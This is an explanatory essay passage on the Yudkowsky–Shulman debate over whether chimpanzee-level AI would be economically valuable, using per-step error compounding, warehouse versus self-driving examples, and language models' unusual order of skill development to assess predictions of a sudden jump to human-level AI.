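Yudkowsky told Shulman that AI might reach a chimpanzee's level without much economic effect, because "chimps are not very valuable". He expects the economy to make little use of such systems, or even of systems at the level of a person who understands very little. But he expects AI's abilities to compound quickly once it can think in a fully general way. Anyone who judged progress by revenue would then see little happening for years, followed by a sudden change.

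This could happen even if the underlying ability improved smoothly. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. A machine that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in only 12% of attempts, which makes it nearly useless. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. Yudkowsky's example is a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations on the road and is still worth almost nothing.

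Shulman disagrees and expects a lot of economic value to appear before human-level AI, because even weaker systems can have advantages such as enormous experience. Factories, warehouses and software companies can adopt such systems without waiting for much regulatory approval. A warehouse can also give a robot only the jobs it does well and leave the rest to people, whereas a self-driving car has to cope with almost everything it meets.

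An AI with a chimpanzee's intelligence could also be more useful than a real chimpanzee. Developers could choose its goals, run it around the clock, and copy it once it was trained, whereas each chimpanzee has to be trained separately and can't be persuaded to do a job like sorting parcels all night. The AI would need some way to understand instructions, which chimpanzees largely lack, but developers can use a language model for that. Yudkowsky's remark is therefore convincing about animals but much less convincing about machines with the same abilities.

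### Machines that learned human culture first

Language models provide a test that biology can't, because they learned from human culture without first going through an ape-like stage. They support the claim that scale matters. Researchers used results from smaller models to predict how well GPT-3 would perform, and Yudkowsky counted its success as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if GPT-4 achieved the scores that the trend predicted without seeming much smarter in conversation, but it did seem much smarter.

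But as these models were scaled up, they didn't gain abilities in the order in which animals evolved them. They learned to solve Olympiad problems while machines still lacked much of an ape's ability to explore and learn for itself. Such a model is ahead of people in some ways and behind apes in others, so we can't use human and chimpanzee brain sizes to estimate how far it is from human level.

The models also make it harder to tell which innovation is missing. Kulveit points out that GPT-4 forgets what it learned in a conversation once a new one begins. If lasting learning, which apes have, requires another innovation, then that innovation is needed to reach the ape's level, and the step from ape to human may be easier than language models' current weaknesses suggest.

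Culture best explains the models' unusual order of development. They could skip thousands of years of discovery because people had written down the results. But extending a culture is harder than receiving one. To build on their own discoveries, machines have to retain what they learn and pass it on. Developers can already do part of this by training a new model on examples written by an earlier one, but people still largely decide what to keep.

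Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would have low value until a sudden change doesn't fit language models very well. They became useful for programming while they still lacked many of an ape's abilities, much as Shulman expected of systems with huge experience and weaker general intelligence. The prediction may still hold for household robots, because a robot that ruins one chore in five could be hard to sell.

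There may never be an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities but no human culture. Developers already build robot models from networks trained on text and images, so the first machine with a chimpanzee's full range of abilities may also have been trained on more text than any person could read. It might then already have most of what separates a chimpanzee from a human.
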